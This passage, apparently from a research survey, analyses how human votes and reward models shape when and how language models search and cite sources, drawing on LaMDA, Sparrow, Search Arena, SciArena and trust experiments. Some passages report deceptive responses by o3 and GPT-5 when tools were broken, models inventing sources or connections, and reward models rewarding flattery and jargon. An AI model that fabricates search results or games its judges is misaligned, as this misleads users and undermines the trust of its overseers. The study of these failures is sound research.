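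A user asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and its draft reply included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. Miró was active until the late 1960s, but Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The model searched for both names, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with the fact that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement. In tests, known sources supported 73.2 percent of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the world.

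The workers' labels nearly described when a search was needed, but they recorded whether people knew a claim, not whether the model did. Google treated a claim as common knowledge if three workers all knew it to be true. A large model may reliably know many facts that three crowdworkers don't, and may get wrong some that they do. A model that copies these labels perfectly will search when a typical person would want a source, which is sensible if the aim is to let users check the answer. It would search too often if the aim were only to answer correctly with as few searches as possible.

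BlenderBot 3 decided whether to search in a separate step, in which the model read only the latest message and wrote either "do search" or "do not search". Shuster and colleagues derived the labels for this step from existing data. They labelled every question from three datasets, including TriviaQA, "do search". In conversations where people could consult retrieved text, the researchers labelled a turn according to whether the person had used that text. In casual conversations, they used "do search" if the text mentioned a named entity, such as a person or place, and "do not search" otherwise.

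None of these labels depended on whether BlenderBot 3 could answer without searching. Labelling all of TriviaQA as needing a search looks especially doubtful, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 8B answered those questions less accurately when it always retrieved than when it never did. The labels based on human behaviour have the same weakness as LaMDA's, because people look up what they don't know themselves, which may differ from what the model can't answer without searching.

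### Complaints about searches

Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with a bot about tasks such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas. After each reply, the worker marked whether it was satisfactory and chose one of four options: the bot needed a better search query, it should have made better use of the results, it had some other problem, or nothing was wrong. Workers who chose the first option wrote a better query, which the bot had to use on its next turn. No option let workers report that the bot had searched needlessly or had failed to search when it should have.

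The study shows that a judgment of the finished reply may teach a model little about the steps before it. The table gives results for SeeKeR, one of Meta's search-based chatbots, after training on different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback used to train SeeKeR | Replies with no problem | Replies where people blamed the query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 11.9% |
| Ratings of replies as good or bad, used to pick among candidates | 53.7% | 11.7% |
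| Better replies written by people | 52.2% | 11.1% |
| Better queries and relevant passages chosen by people | 56.7% | 8.6% |

Ratings and rewritten replies made the bot better overall but barely reduced complaints about its queries. Training on the corrected queries and passages cut those complaints by more than a quarter. The set-up explains part of this difference, since picking among finished replies can't improve a query the bot has already sent. The result still suggests that feedback works best when it addresses the step that went wrong.

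The workers' complaints were not reliable. The first BlenderBot had no internet access, yet workers blamed the search query for 11.9 percent of its replies, the same share as for SeeKeR. They may have been guessing at why a reply was bad, or they may have meant that the bot should have searched. If they meant the latter, workers chose some of the "better query" labels because the bot had not searched, but the researchers used those labels only to improve queries.

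### How Sparrow chose between answers with and without evidence

At each turn, Sparrow's raters chose the best of four possible replies, two written from memory and two from Google results, which were shown as evidence. This comparison teaches the model when to search. Glaese and colleagues note that each choice gives information about the quality of the reply, the query and the decision to show evidence. Before seeing any replies, the raters also answered a separate question about whether the system should search, but the researchers used those answers only to test Sparrow.

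In the first of two methods for deciding when to search, the model produced whichever was more likely to come next in the conversation, a search query or a direct reply. With only a prompt to guide it, the model used evidence on 70 percent of the turns where raters wanted it. After fine-tuning on the replies that raters preferred, it did so on 84 percent. However, the share of its evidence-based replies that raters found plausible and supported fell from 70 to 57 percent.

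The second method, which the final system used, postponed the decision until after the search. Sparrow wrote four replies from memory, sent two queries to Google, and wrote four more replies from the results. Reward models then scored all eight, and the user saw the one with the highest score:

$$R = \sigma\big(R_{\text{pref}} - \bar{R}_{\text{pref}}\big)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule},i}\right)^{1/n}$$

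The first factor is the probability that raters would prefer the reply to one with an average score. The second combines the estimated probabilities that the reply follows each of $n$ rules, such as not giving medical advice. Breaking one rule lowers the score only slightly because of the $n$-th root. With the 23 rules used in training, a reply that has only a 10 percent chance of following one rule and certainly follows the rest loses less than 10 percent of its score. An attractive reply with web evidence could therefore score highest despite breaking a rule. Consistent with this, Glaese and colleagues report that Sparrow often found convincing search results to support replies on medical and financial topics.

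This method does not avoid any searches, because Sparrow searches twice before every reply, even to "How are you?", and the method only determines whether to use the results. Reinforcement learning did not train the model to make that choice before searching either. In each training attempt, the prompt specified whether the model should write a query or a reply, so the votes improved both kinds of writing, but the reward model still chose between them.

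Sparrow's decisions about whether a reply needed evidence matched raters' judgments about 90 percent of the time. Glaese and colleagues consider this a strong result because they trained it only on preferences. But the 631 test turns included replies to 100 conversational questions, where the right choice is obvious, and a system could do well just by telling factual questions from small talk. They give the radius of the Earth as an example of a question that should trigger a search, though a large model could probably answer it without one. The test therefore measures whether Sparrow provides sources when people expect them, not whether it can identify the questions it would get wrong without searching.

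The raters' own labels were also unstable. In 7 percent of cases, they had asked for evidence but Sparrow gave none. In about half of these, the raters changed their minds after reading the reply and agreed that evidence would not have helped. In some of the others, Sparrow had correctly declined to answer, or the search had returned only poor results.

### What replaced these systems

Researchers soon looked for ways to teach a model to search without a person judging every example. Lin and colleagues describe Toolformer, which learned from text with automatically inserted tool calls, and Self-RAG, which learned to write a marker when it should retrieve more evidence. Later search agents learn mainly by reinforcement learning with a live or simulated search engine, often with a reward for a correct final answer. The model can then learn when searching helps instead of copying when a person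 would search.

In August 2025, ChatGPT combined a fast model with a slower one that reasons before answering, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A separate program, called a router, chose between them for each message, based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the user's explicit wishes and the likely need for tools. OpenAI kept training the router on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often responses were correct.

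The router chose a model, not a tool, so user preferences affected the decision to call a tool only indirectly. The card does not report the weight of each signal or the router's effect on tool use. Users may switch to the slower model when they notice a poor answer, but their behaviour is an incomplete guide to errors because they have no reason to switch if they believe a false answer.

Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance after the launch, and that many people, who had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, blamed the router. OpenAI had already planned to merge the two models, so the system card describes an arrangement that was meant to be temporary.

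The same card describes tool training that did not depend on votes. OpenAI disabled or broke the browsing tools in some training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. In a test with broken tools, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive responses 11 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for OpenAI's earlier o3. Voters could easily miss such deception, because an invented search result can look like a real one.

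### How a vote on a finished answer changes the search rate

The KL-limited objective makes it possible to calculate how far votes can shift the decision to search. Its optimum, as given earlier, multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results. Let $S$ be all the responses to a question that include a search and $N$ all those that don't. Adding up the probabilities in each group and dividing one total by the other cancels the rescaling:

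$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(S)}{P_{\text{after}}(N)} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(S)}{P_{\text{before}}(N)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau} \mid S\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau} \mid N\big]}$$

The averages are over responses that the starting model would write. The result applies to DPO too.

Now suppose that searching doesn't change whether the answer is correct, or anything else that voters care about, but leaves visible traces such as links. If voters like these traces, the reward model learns to add a bonus $b$ to every response that has them. The rewards in the two groups then differ only by $b$, and the equation reduces to

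$$\text{odds of searching after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{b/\tau}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a bonus of 0.2 means that 55 percent of voters prefer the answer with the links over the same answer without them. If τ is 0.1, this small bonus multiplies the odds of searching by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that searched half the time before training will search 88 percent of the time afterwards, with no gain in accuracy.

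| Search rate before training | Bonus 0.2, τ = 1 | Bonus 0.2, τ = 0.1 | Bonus 0.2, τ = 0.05 | Penalty 0.2, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 28% | 74% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 65% | 93% | 3% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% | 12% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% | 99.8% | 55% |

When τ is 1 and the model starts at 50 percent, its final search rate equals the share of voters who prefer the links. With a smaller τ, training exaggerates the majority's preference.

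Searching often changes accuracy as well. The first equation assumes that training can directly make the correct responses to each question more likely. On a new question, a model often can't distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and can change only how often it searches. Training then multiplies the odds of searching by $e^{\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the average reward with a search minus the average reward without one.

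Suppose a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one and τ is 0.1. On one question, searching raises accuracy from 60 to 80 percent, so $\Delta$ is 0.2 without any bonus. On another, searching lowers accuracy from 95 to 93 percent, so $\Delta$ is −0.02. A model that starts out searching 50 percent of the time ends up searching 88 percent of the time on the first question and 45 percent on the second. If links earn a bonus of 0.2, these rates become 98 and 86 percent.

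The bonus counts as much as 20 points of accuracy, so the model searches almost as often when searching slightly hurts accuracy as it would without the bonus when searching helps a lot. It still searches more on the question where searching helps, but the difference in search rate shrinks from 43 points to 12. On a graph of search rate against error rate, the bonus raises the whole line and flattens it near the top.

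### When voters dislike searching

Voters may instead dislike the wait or the extra text. If they subtract 0.2 from responses that include a search, the same equations apply with $b = -0.2$. When searching has no effect on accuracy, the search rate falls from 50 to 12 percent. On the question where searching raises accuracy by 20 points, the penalty cancels the gain, and the model still searches half the time. With a penalty of 0.3, it would search only 27 percent of the time on that question. This is under-calling unless the drawbacks of searching really are that large.

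People who compare finished answers don't have to wait for the search, so their votes can reflect the length of an answer but not the delay. Glaese and colleagues set a minimum response time of six seconds when they asked people to rate how trustworthy they found Sparrow and a version without search, so that speed would not affect the ratings. This makes the comparison of answers fairer, but a model trained on such ratings would learn nothing about how much users mind waiting. Users of a live product do wait, so signals such as those that trained OpenAI's router could raise or lower the search rate.

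### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, but developers often stop earlier. Nakano and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.02. With that weight and a bonus of 0.2, the optimum would be to search practically every time. They stopped training their largest model at a KL divergence of about 12 nats per attempt (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). Raising a search rate from 50 to 88 percent takes only 0.33 nats, and raising it to 100 percent takes 0.69. A limit of 12 nats on the whole response would therefore be more than enough to change the decision to search completely, though changes in the model's writing might use up the limit first.

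Training multiplies a model's starting odds of searching. No finite bonus or penalty can therefore change whether a model searches if it starts out never searching or, like WebGPT and GopherCite, always searching.

The bonus may also vary by question. Sparrow's reward model gave high scores to factual replies with clear evidence and lower scores to replies with unnecessary evidence. In effect, it had learned a positive bonus for factual questions and a negative one for small talk. This is better than a uniform bonus, but it would still encourage searches for facts the language model can state correctly without searching.

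Sparrow picked the highest-scoring reply, which involves no τ, so the effect of a bonus depends on how close the scores are. Suppose the score gap between the best reply with evidence and the best reply without it follows a bell curve across questions, centred on zero. If the standard deviation is 1, a bonus of 0.2 raises the share of chosen replies with evidence from 50 to 58 percent. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same bonus raises the share to 98 percent. Scores are likely to be close when both replies give the same correct answer, so a small bonus has the most influence on questions where the search was unnecessary.

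## What people reward when they compare answers with sources

The calculation of search rates was based on the assumption that voters like visible sources. The main evidence on this comes from Search Arena, a public website where a user puts a question to two anonymous assistants with web search and votes for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) published seven weeks of the site's data in *Search Arena*, with 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries and compared 13 models, nearly all of them search models from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI.

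The answers came with links that users could open, and users could choose either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. Only 19 percent of the questions asked for a single fact. Most of the others asked for things such as recommendations, analysis or instructions, which may have no single correct answer. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68 percent of the time, leaving out ties. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the votes are informative, but they also reflect a good deal of personal taste or chance.

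### What predicted the votes

Nearly every vote was between two answers from search models, so Miroyan and colleagues could not simply count how often searching won. They tested instead whether answers with more citations won more often, using a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for features of the answers:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \beta_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $d_k$ is the difference between the answers on feature $k$, and $\beta_k$ is the coefficient for that feature. Because the formula includes the models' strengths, a positive coefficient for citations can't come merely from strong models citing more. The researchers normalised the differences, so each coefficient gives the effect of a one-unit lead on a rescaled measure, not of one extra link.

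The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. If two models are equally strong and their answers differ only in this feature, the answer with a one-unit lead should win with probability $\sigma(0.209)$, or 55.2 percent. The coefficient is close to the bonus of 0.2 in the earlier examples, which raised a search rate from 50 to 88 percent when τ was 0.1.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead |
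|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Length, on factual lookups only | 0.156 | 53.9% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Citations that contradict their claim | Not significant | – |

The number of citations mattered most for questions that asked for analysis and had no significant effect for requests for guidance, such as help with a software problem. Users somewhat preferred answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow (coefficient 0.073), community sites and blogs (0.061), or social media (0.057), and were somewhat less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). The researchers read some of the rejected answers and found Wikipedia articles that were too broad for the question or out of date, as in one answer about sports news.

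Miroyan and colleagues stress that all of these figures are correlations. Longer answers have room for more citations, and the paper describes controlling for length, citation count and type of source together only in its recalculation of the models' rankings. Part of the 0.209 may therefore reflect a preference for length. An answer with more citations may also come from a more thorough search and contain better information. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9 percent of its contests when set to use more search results and 57.6 percent at its medium setting, but at the higher setting it also wrote longer answers and cited more sources. Raising the same setting made no significant difference for GPT-4o.

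People did not always prefer the models that cited more sources. Perplexity's reasoning models cited fewer sources than its comparable models without reasoning, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant pages, but people preferred them more often.

Accuracy on short factual questions predicted the votes poorly. With search, GPT-4o mini answered 91.2 percent of 500 such questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6 percent. On the Search Arena questions that asked for facts or a summary of facts, GPT-4o mini won 30 percent of its comparisons and Gemini won 68 percent. Users' questions may have been harder than the test questions, so Gemini may have been more accurate on them. But a reward model trained on these votes would learn to score Gemini's answers well above GPT-4o mini's, even though the two models scored almost the same on the test.

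### Citations that do not support the claim

A preference for citations would do less harm if people rewarded only those that support the answer. Many citations do not support it. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines in 2023 and found that citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences, and that 74.5 percent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

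To see whether voters noticed if cited pages supported an answer's claims, Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations from each type of question, 780 in total, and downloaded more than 20,000 of the cited pages. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims and judged whether the cited page supported each claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The researchers then added the count of each kind of citation to their regression. Irrelevant citations had nearly the same coefficient as supporting ones (0.273 against 0.285), and the researchers conclude that users do not distinguish between them.

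That conclusion is plausible, but the two similar coefficients are weaker evidence for it than they appear. An answer that makes more claims will tend to have more supporting citations and more irrelevant ones, so both coefficients could be positive because voters like fuller answers. A better test would compare answers with the same number of citations but different shares of supporting ones. The sample is also small. If the researchers scaled each feature to a standard deviation of one, a coefficient from 780 votes would have a margin of error of about ±0.14, so voters might favour supporting citations by a useful amount without this test detecting it.

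A claim can be true even if its citation is irrelevant, so a user who already knew it was true could reasonably vote for the answer despite the bad link. In the cases the researchers inspected, models had cited loosely related pages, invented connections or drawn conclusions that went slightly beyond the page. The result for contradicting citations is the hardest to interpret, because if contradictions were rare, the regression might not detect even a strong dislike of them.

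### The same model with and without search

The study's closest test of whether searching itself wins votes compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its search tool on and off. The two versions competed against each other in Text Arena, a sister site for ordinary chat where users don't expect a web search. The researchers hid the citations there so that voters could not reward the links. In a separate test, the version without search competed against the search models in Search Arena.

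| Setting | Search preferred | No search preferred | Ties | Search's share of decided votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, citations hidden | 143 | 156 | 245 | 48% |
| Search Arena | 126 | 90 | 99 | 58% |

In ordinary chat, the two versions did about equally well. With 299 decided votes, search's true share could be from about 42 to 53 percent. In Search Arena the range is about 52 to 65 percent, so search had a real advantage. The paper's p-values, 0.244 and 0.009, match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give about 0.49 and 0.017, which support the same conclusions.

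The totals hide differences between types of question.

| Type of question | Ordinary chat, citations hidden | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Factual lookup | Search preferred (p = 0.012) | Search preferred (p = 0.00006) |
| Summary of information from several sources | Leaned towards search (p = 0.095) | Leaned towards search (p = 0.092) |
| Text processing, such as translating or rephrasing | Leaned towards no search (p = 0.077) | No clear difference reported |
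| Analysis, creative writing and guidance | Many ties | Fewer ties than in ordinary chat |

In Search Arena, only the preference for search on factual lookups remains statistically significant after correcting for tests on eight types of question. The rest of the pattern still makes sense, because a search can supply a missing fact but does little to help rephrase an email. The researchers suggest that the search version gave more exact dates, figures and names, while the version without search organised text better. In a sample of answers to factual questions, exact details appeared in 54 percent of the search version's answers and 41 percent of the other version's. This difference fits their suggestion but could easily be due to chance.

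Votes like those in ordinary chat could teach a model when to search. Users compare answers written with and without access to search, and they favour those written with it on factual questions, even when no links are visible, but not on every kind of question. However, the votes don't account for the resources a search uses. In 45 percent of these comparisons, users saw too little difference to choose a winner, which is a good reason not to spend resources on a search. A training set that keeps only the votes with a winner loses that evidence.

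The Search Arena result could have several causes. Users there ask more questions that need current information, they can see which answer has citations, and the opponents were different models. With search on, Gemini won about 67 percent of its Search Arena contests, against 42 percent of decided votes with search off. That is a difference of about one point on the Bradley-Terry scale. Assuming citations have a linear effect, links alone would explain this difference only if having no citations counted as a deficit of about five units. Missing information probably explains more of the gap than missing links, though the different opponents make the comparison rough. A contest on the same questions with all citations hidden would separate the two explanations, but the researchers hid citations only in ordinary chat.

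### Researchers preferred fewer citations

A study of votes by scientists found the opposite effect for the number of citations. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the site that most of the votes come from, which is like Search Arena but for questions about scientific literature. When a researcher asks a question, the site retrieves passages from papers and gives the best 30 to two language models. Each model writes a plain-text answer with citations but no headings or bullet points, and the researcher votes.

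Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, leaving out ties and any pair in which an answer had no citations. They measured the number of citations separately from their diversity, which is how widely an answer spreads its citations over different sources (entropy again, with base-2 logarithms). An answer that cites eight papers once each has eight citations and a diversity of 3. Citing each of those papers twice raises the number of citations to 16 but leaves the diversity at 3, while citing two papers four times each gives eight citations and a diversity of 1.

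Their regression also controlled for answer length, how much content appeared in only one of the answers, the average age of the cited papers, and differences between models and between question types. They repeated the analysis, with slightly different features, on 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, in which people who had or were studying for doctorates judged answers in their own fields. The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changes when it leads the other by one standard deviation on a given feature.

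| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Length | −1.2 points (not significant) | +21.4 points |
| Unique content | +4.2 points | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Mismatch between citations and reference list | – | −10.1 points |

These voters preferred answers that drew on more sources but cited them fewer times. In ResearchQA they also penalised answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list, which is a visible sign of careless or invented citations. The age of the cited papers made no significant difference in SciArena.

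The SciArena estimates are more reliable than ResearchQA's. Every ResearchQA comparison was between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression had no term for which model wrote which answer. If people preferred one model for other reasons, and that model also cited more varied sources, the estimated effect of diversity would include some of that preference. With only 169 comparisons, the effect of the number of citations could also be anywhere from −12.9 points to almost zero.

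### Why the two groups of voters differ

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Hou and colleagues estimate the effect of extra citations while holding diversity fixed, so the extra citations mostly repeat the same sources. In Search Arena, a higher count can also mean more sources. An answer that led by one standard deviation in both diversity and number of citations would lose about 1.8 points in SciArena and gain about 5.2 in ResearchQA, so even these results don't show that people simply dislike citations.

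Retrieval is another likely reason. Both SciArena models worked from the same 30 passages, so extra citations could not indicate a better search. In Search Arena, each model ran its own searches, so an answer with more sources could also contain information that the other lacked. If that explains the positive coefficient, Search Arena users were partly rewarding useful research.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a regression on the SciArena votes and found a coefficient of 0.039 for the number of citations, which would give an answer with a one-unit lead a 51 percent chance of winning. The coefficient is positive but far smaller than Search Arena's 0.209, though the two scales may not match exactly. The comparison still suggests that SciArena's voters and shared passages shrink the effect almost to nothing, and that Hou and colleagues' additional controls then make it negative.

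Expertise may contribute too. A scientist can often judge a claim without relying on its citation, and may see a string of references as padding. In a small user study, four researchers told Zhao and colleagues that ChatGPT and Perplexity sometimes cited blogs or media articles, which they trusted less than papers. Search Arena users, by contrast, slightly favoured answers that cited blogs and community sites. But they also asked different questions, and a forum post may be the best source for a software problem.

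The scientists could look up the cited papers and Search Arena users could open the links, which weakens access to sources as an explanation for the difference between the groups. One group may have checked sources more often than the other, but neither analysis accounts for that.

Neither regression measures how much people prefer an answer with sources to one without, which is usually the choice a model faces when deciding whether to search. SciArena's answers were all supposed to have citations, and Hou and colleagues excluded those that had none. Search Arena mostly compared answers with a few links to answers with several.

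### Adding links to the same text

Experiments on trust come closer to that choice, because researchers can add links to an answer without changing its words. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers without searching, and the researchers cut them to at most three sentences. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations per answer. Some people's citations were the top Google results for the answer's text, while others' were random links from earlier participants' questions.

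Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was significant, but the increase from one to five was not. Because one citation brought most of the gain, this pattern would favour running one search over none but gives little reason to run several.

After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 and that making the citations random removed 0.268 of this increase, leaving about a third. Participants checked a citation, by hovering over it to display its address, on only 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10 percent). When they checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly below the average for answers with no citations.

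People checked too few answers for checking to explain the whole penalty for random links. Answers with relevant citations averaged about 8.25, which was 0.7 higher than the 7.55 for checked answers with random ones. If people penalised random links only on the tenth of answers they checked, average trust would fall by about 0.07, not the observed 0.27. The researchers found no general drop in trust after people checked a link, which might have explained the rest. The two groups may have differed in how generously they rated, and this is harder to rule out because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent. In that case, random links could have kept more than a third of the benefit of citations.

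A much larger experiment found smaller effects. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group saw the answers with reference links, and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, using a 7-point scale. References raised the average rating by 0.091 and willingness to share the answer by 0.121. The standard errors were also calculated as if each person's nine ratings were independent, but both effects remained significant in a check that repeatedly reshuffled the group assignments.

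To test whether people noticed faulty references, Li and Aral replaced one link in each of seven answers. Five of the new links were broken or invalid, and two worked but were irrelevant. Trust fell by 0.021, which was not significant. Taken at face value, the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.05, so one bad link removed at most about half the benefit of an answer's references. But many answers still had other, valid links. The test of irrelevant links alone is too imprecise to support a conclusion, because its margin of error is larger than the benefit of references.

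References helped more with people who had less education or worked outside technology, which fits the idea that experts rely on references less. Participants given references also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, especially the first one they saw. Even so, participants whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust that answer significantly less.

Signs of doubt lowered trust by more than references raised it. When Li and Aral coloured statements to show where Google had found conflicting or no evidence, trust fell by 0.157, and it fell further when only the doubtful statements were highlighted. If people vote the same way, they would reward an answer for displaying links and penalise it for being open about its uncertainty.

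The ratings collected by Ding and colleagues can be roughly converted into votes between two answers. Individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If they followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer with relevant citations would score higher than a randomly chosen answer without any about 55 percent of the time. The links might sway more votes when one person compares two versions of the same answer, because there would be fewer other differences to judge. The study is the most direct evidence that people reward the appearance of sourcing, since GPT-4 had not used the cited pages to write its answers.

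### Which claims people want cited

People want sources for some statements more than others. Ando and Harada (2026) showed 402 people pairs of sentences and asked which one should have a citation, in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*. The sentences came from Wikipedia, where editors had flagged each for a problem, such as vague wording, missing details, technical jargon or a medical claim without a source. After broken sentences were removed, 2,596 pairs remained, each judged by one person.

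People preferred medical sentences to those in each of the seven other categories. They chose them over vague sentences 76 percent of the time, over unclear ones 66 percent, and over the rest between 57 and 62 percent. Most comparisons between the other categories were close to even. Each comparison had about 93 pairs, so a result within ten points of 50 percent could be due to chance. People chose sentences containing numbers 61.9 percent of the time, but sentences with personal names only 51.7 percent.

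Like the labels from LaMDA's crowdworkers, these choices show which claims people want to check, not which ones a particular model gets wrong.

Ando and Harada gave the same pairs to 11 language models. The best, from DeepSeek, agreed with the human choice 62.7 percent of the time. It is unclear how much better a model could do, since only one person judged each pair and two people might not agree much more often than that. Ten of the 11 models were more likely than people to choose sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged as needing a citation. Llama 70B chose them 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.7 percent for people. The researchers think the models had absorbed Wikipedia's labels in training. All 11 chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came within a percentage point of the human rate.

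The researchers then used DPO to train five open models on about half of the human choices and tested them on the rest. Agreement with the human choices rose by 11.8 percent for Llama 1B, 9.1 percent for Llama 3B and 9.7 percent for Mistral Large, relative to each model's starting rate. It barely changed for Mistral Small and fell by 1.6 percent for Llama 70B. Llama 1B had started at 50 percent, so it ended at only about 56 percent. About 1,200 human choices were enough to change what some models picked as worth citing, but the training used existing sentences, and the researchers did not test whether the models would search for different things.

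## When reward models favour the look of research

Votes for answers with visible sources only indirectly affect how often a model searches. A reward model or AI judge must learn the preference, and training must then push the model towards it. The model must also respond by searching more often, even though it might earn the same reward by inventing a source or claiming to have checked one. Researchers have shown fairly clearly that reward models learn to give higher scores to answers that look a certain way. They disagree about how far training exploits this, and have barely tested whether it changes the decision to search.

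### How AI judges treat citations

Hou and colleagues compared AI judges with people by giving four language models the same pairs of answers that scientists had judged. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general-purpose models, while Skywork-Critic is a reward model designed to compare answers. Each model read every pair in both orders and picked the better answer, considering relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations. The models could not open the cited papers.

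The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when it led by one standard deviation on each feature. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations, SciArena | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations, SciArena | −3.5 | −2.1 | – | – | −12.8 |
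| Diversity of citations, ResearchQA | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | – | – |
| Number of citations, ResearchQA | −6.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Mismatch with reference list, ResearchQA | −10.1 | – | – | – | – |

On SciArena, all four judges favoured a wider range of sources roughly three to four times as strongly as people did. They differed on the number of citations, which Skywork penalised heavily and two of the others ignored. On the much smaller ResearchQA set, people favoured a wider range of sources more strongly than any of the judges did, so AI judges don't always exaggerate this preference. Unlike people, the judges showed no clear sign of penalising citations that didn't match the reference list.

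These differences could have a large effect on training. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 7-point lead is worth about 0.28 and a 1.8-point lead about 0.07. Suppose searching gives an answer this lead in diversity and changes nothing else, and τ is 0.1. A model that starts by searching half the time would end up searching 94 percent of the time if it learned from the judges, and 67 percent if it learned from people. This assumes that the effect extends to answers with no citations, which Hou and colleagues left out.

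The researchers also damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer's text. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered all four judges' chances of picking that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that references pointed to the wrong pages, lowered them by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. Following the links would reveal this fault, but a judge that sees only the text can't do that.

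It is harder to explain why false years chosen at random from the past hurt an answer more than future years, which are obviously wrong. The judges may have taken the older dates as a sign of outdated research instead of noticing an error, but on SciArena they had shown no significant preference for newer papers.

### Jargon and vague claims

An answer can also look well researched because it uses technical language or touches on many aspects of a subject. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models favour such traits more than people do. They had a language model rewrite answers to add jargon, vagueness, length, list formatting or flattery, then rewrite each result to remove the trait, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

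Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases on average. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They agreed with people much more often about lists, which both favoured. Three commercial AI judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than people did. They picked the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

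The human preference for jargon in the reward models' training data was much weaker. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, people chose that response 54.4 percent of the time. This is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry bonus of about 0.18, close to the 0.2 in the earlier examples. People liked jargon less when the researchers added it on its own, so the jargon in the training pairs may have come with better content. A reward model trained on such data can learn to reward a trait that often accompanies good answers but doesn't make them good.

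Citations could mislead a reward model in the same way, since answers with more sources often contain more information. But Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test citations. Their figures for individual traits are also rough, because they used only 100 pairs per trait.

### Judging research reports

Longer answers make the judge's task harder. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 reward models and AI judges on reports that research agents had written after searching the web. It matched reports on the same question for length, so a judge could not succeed just by picking the longer one. On 160 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better report 91.9 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 81.9 percent. The best conventional reward model, which gives each report a single score, was right 68.1 percent of the time.

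These scores don't measure whether the judges could detect unsupported claims. The correct choices came from other AI judges, which used detailed criteria such as coverage of key points, depth and readability. People with or studying for doctorates then removed cases where they completely disagreed. Nobody checked systematically whether the cited pages supported the reports, so a judge could have scored well without ever detecting a false citation.

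Liu, Zhong and colleagues found that removing all web addresses from the reports barely changed the results, and they conclude that links have little effect on reward models. But they removed the links from both reports in each pair. If links had raised both scores by the same amount, removing them would have left the ranking unchanged, so the test can't show whether links raise a report's score. A better test would remove them from only one report in each pair.

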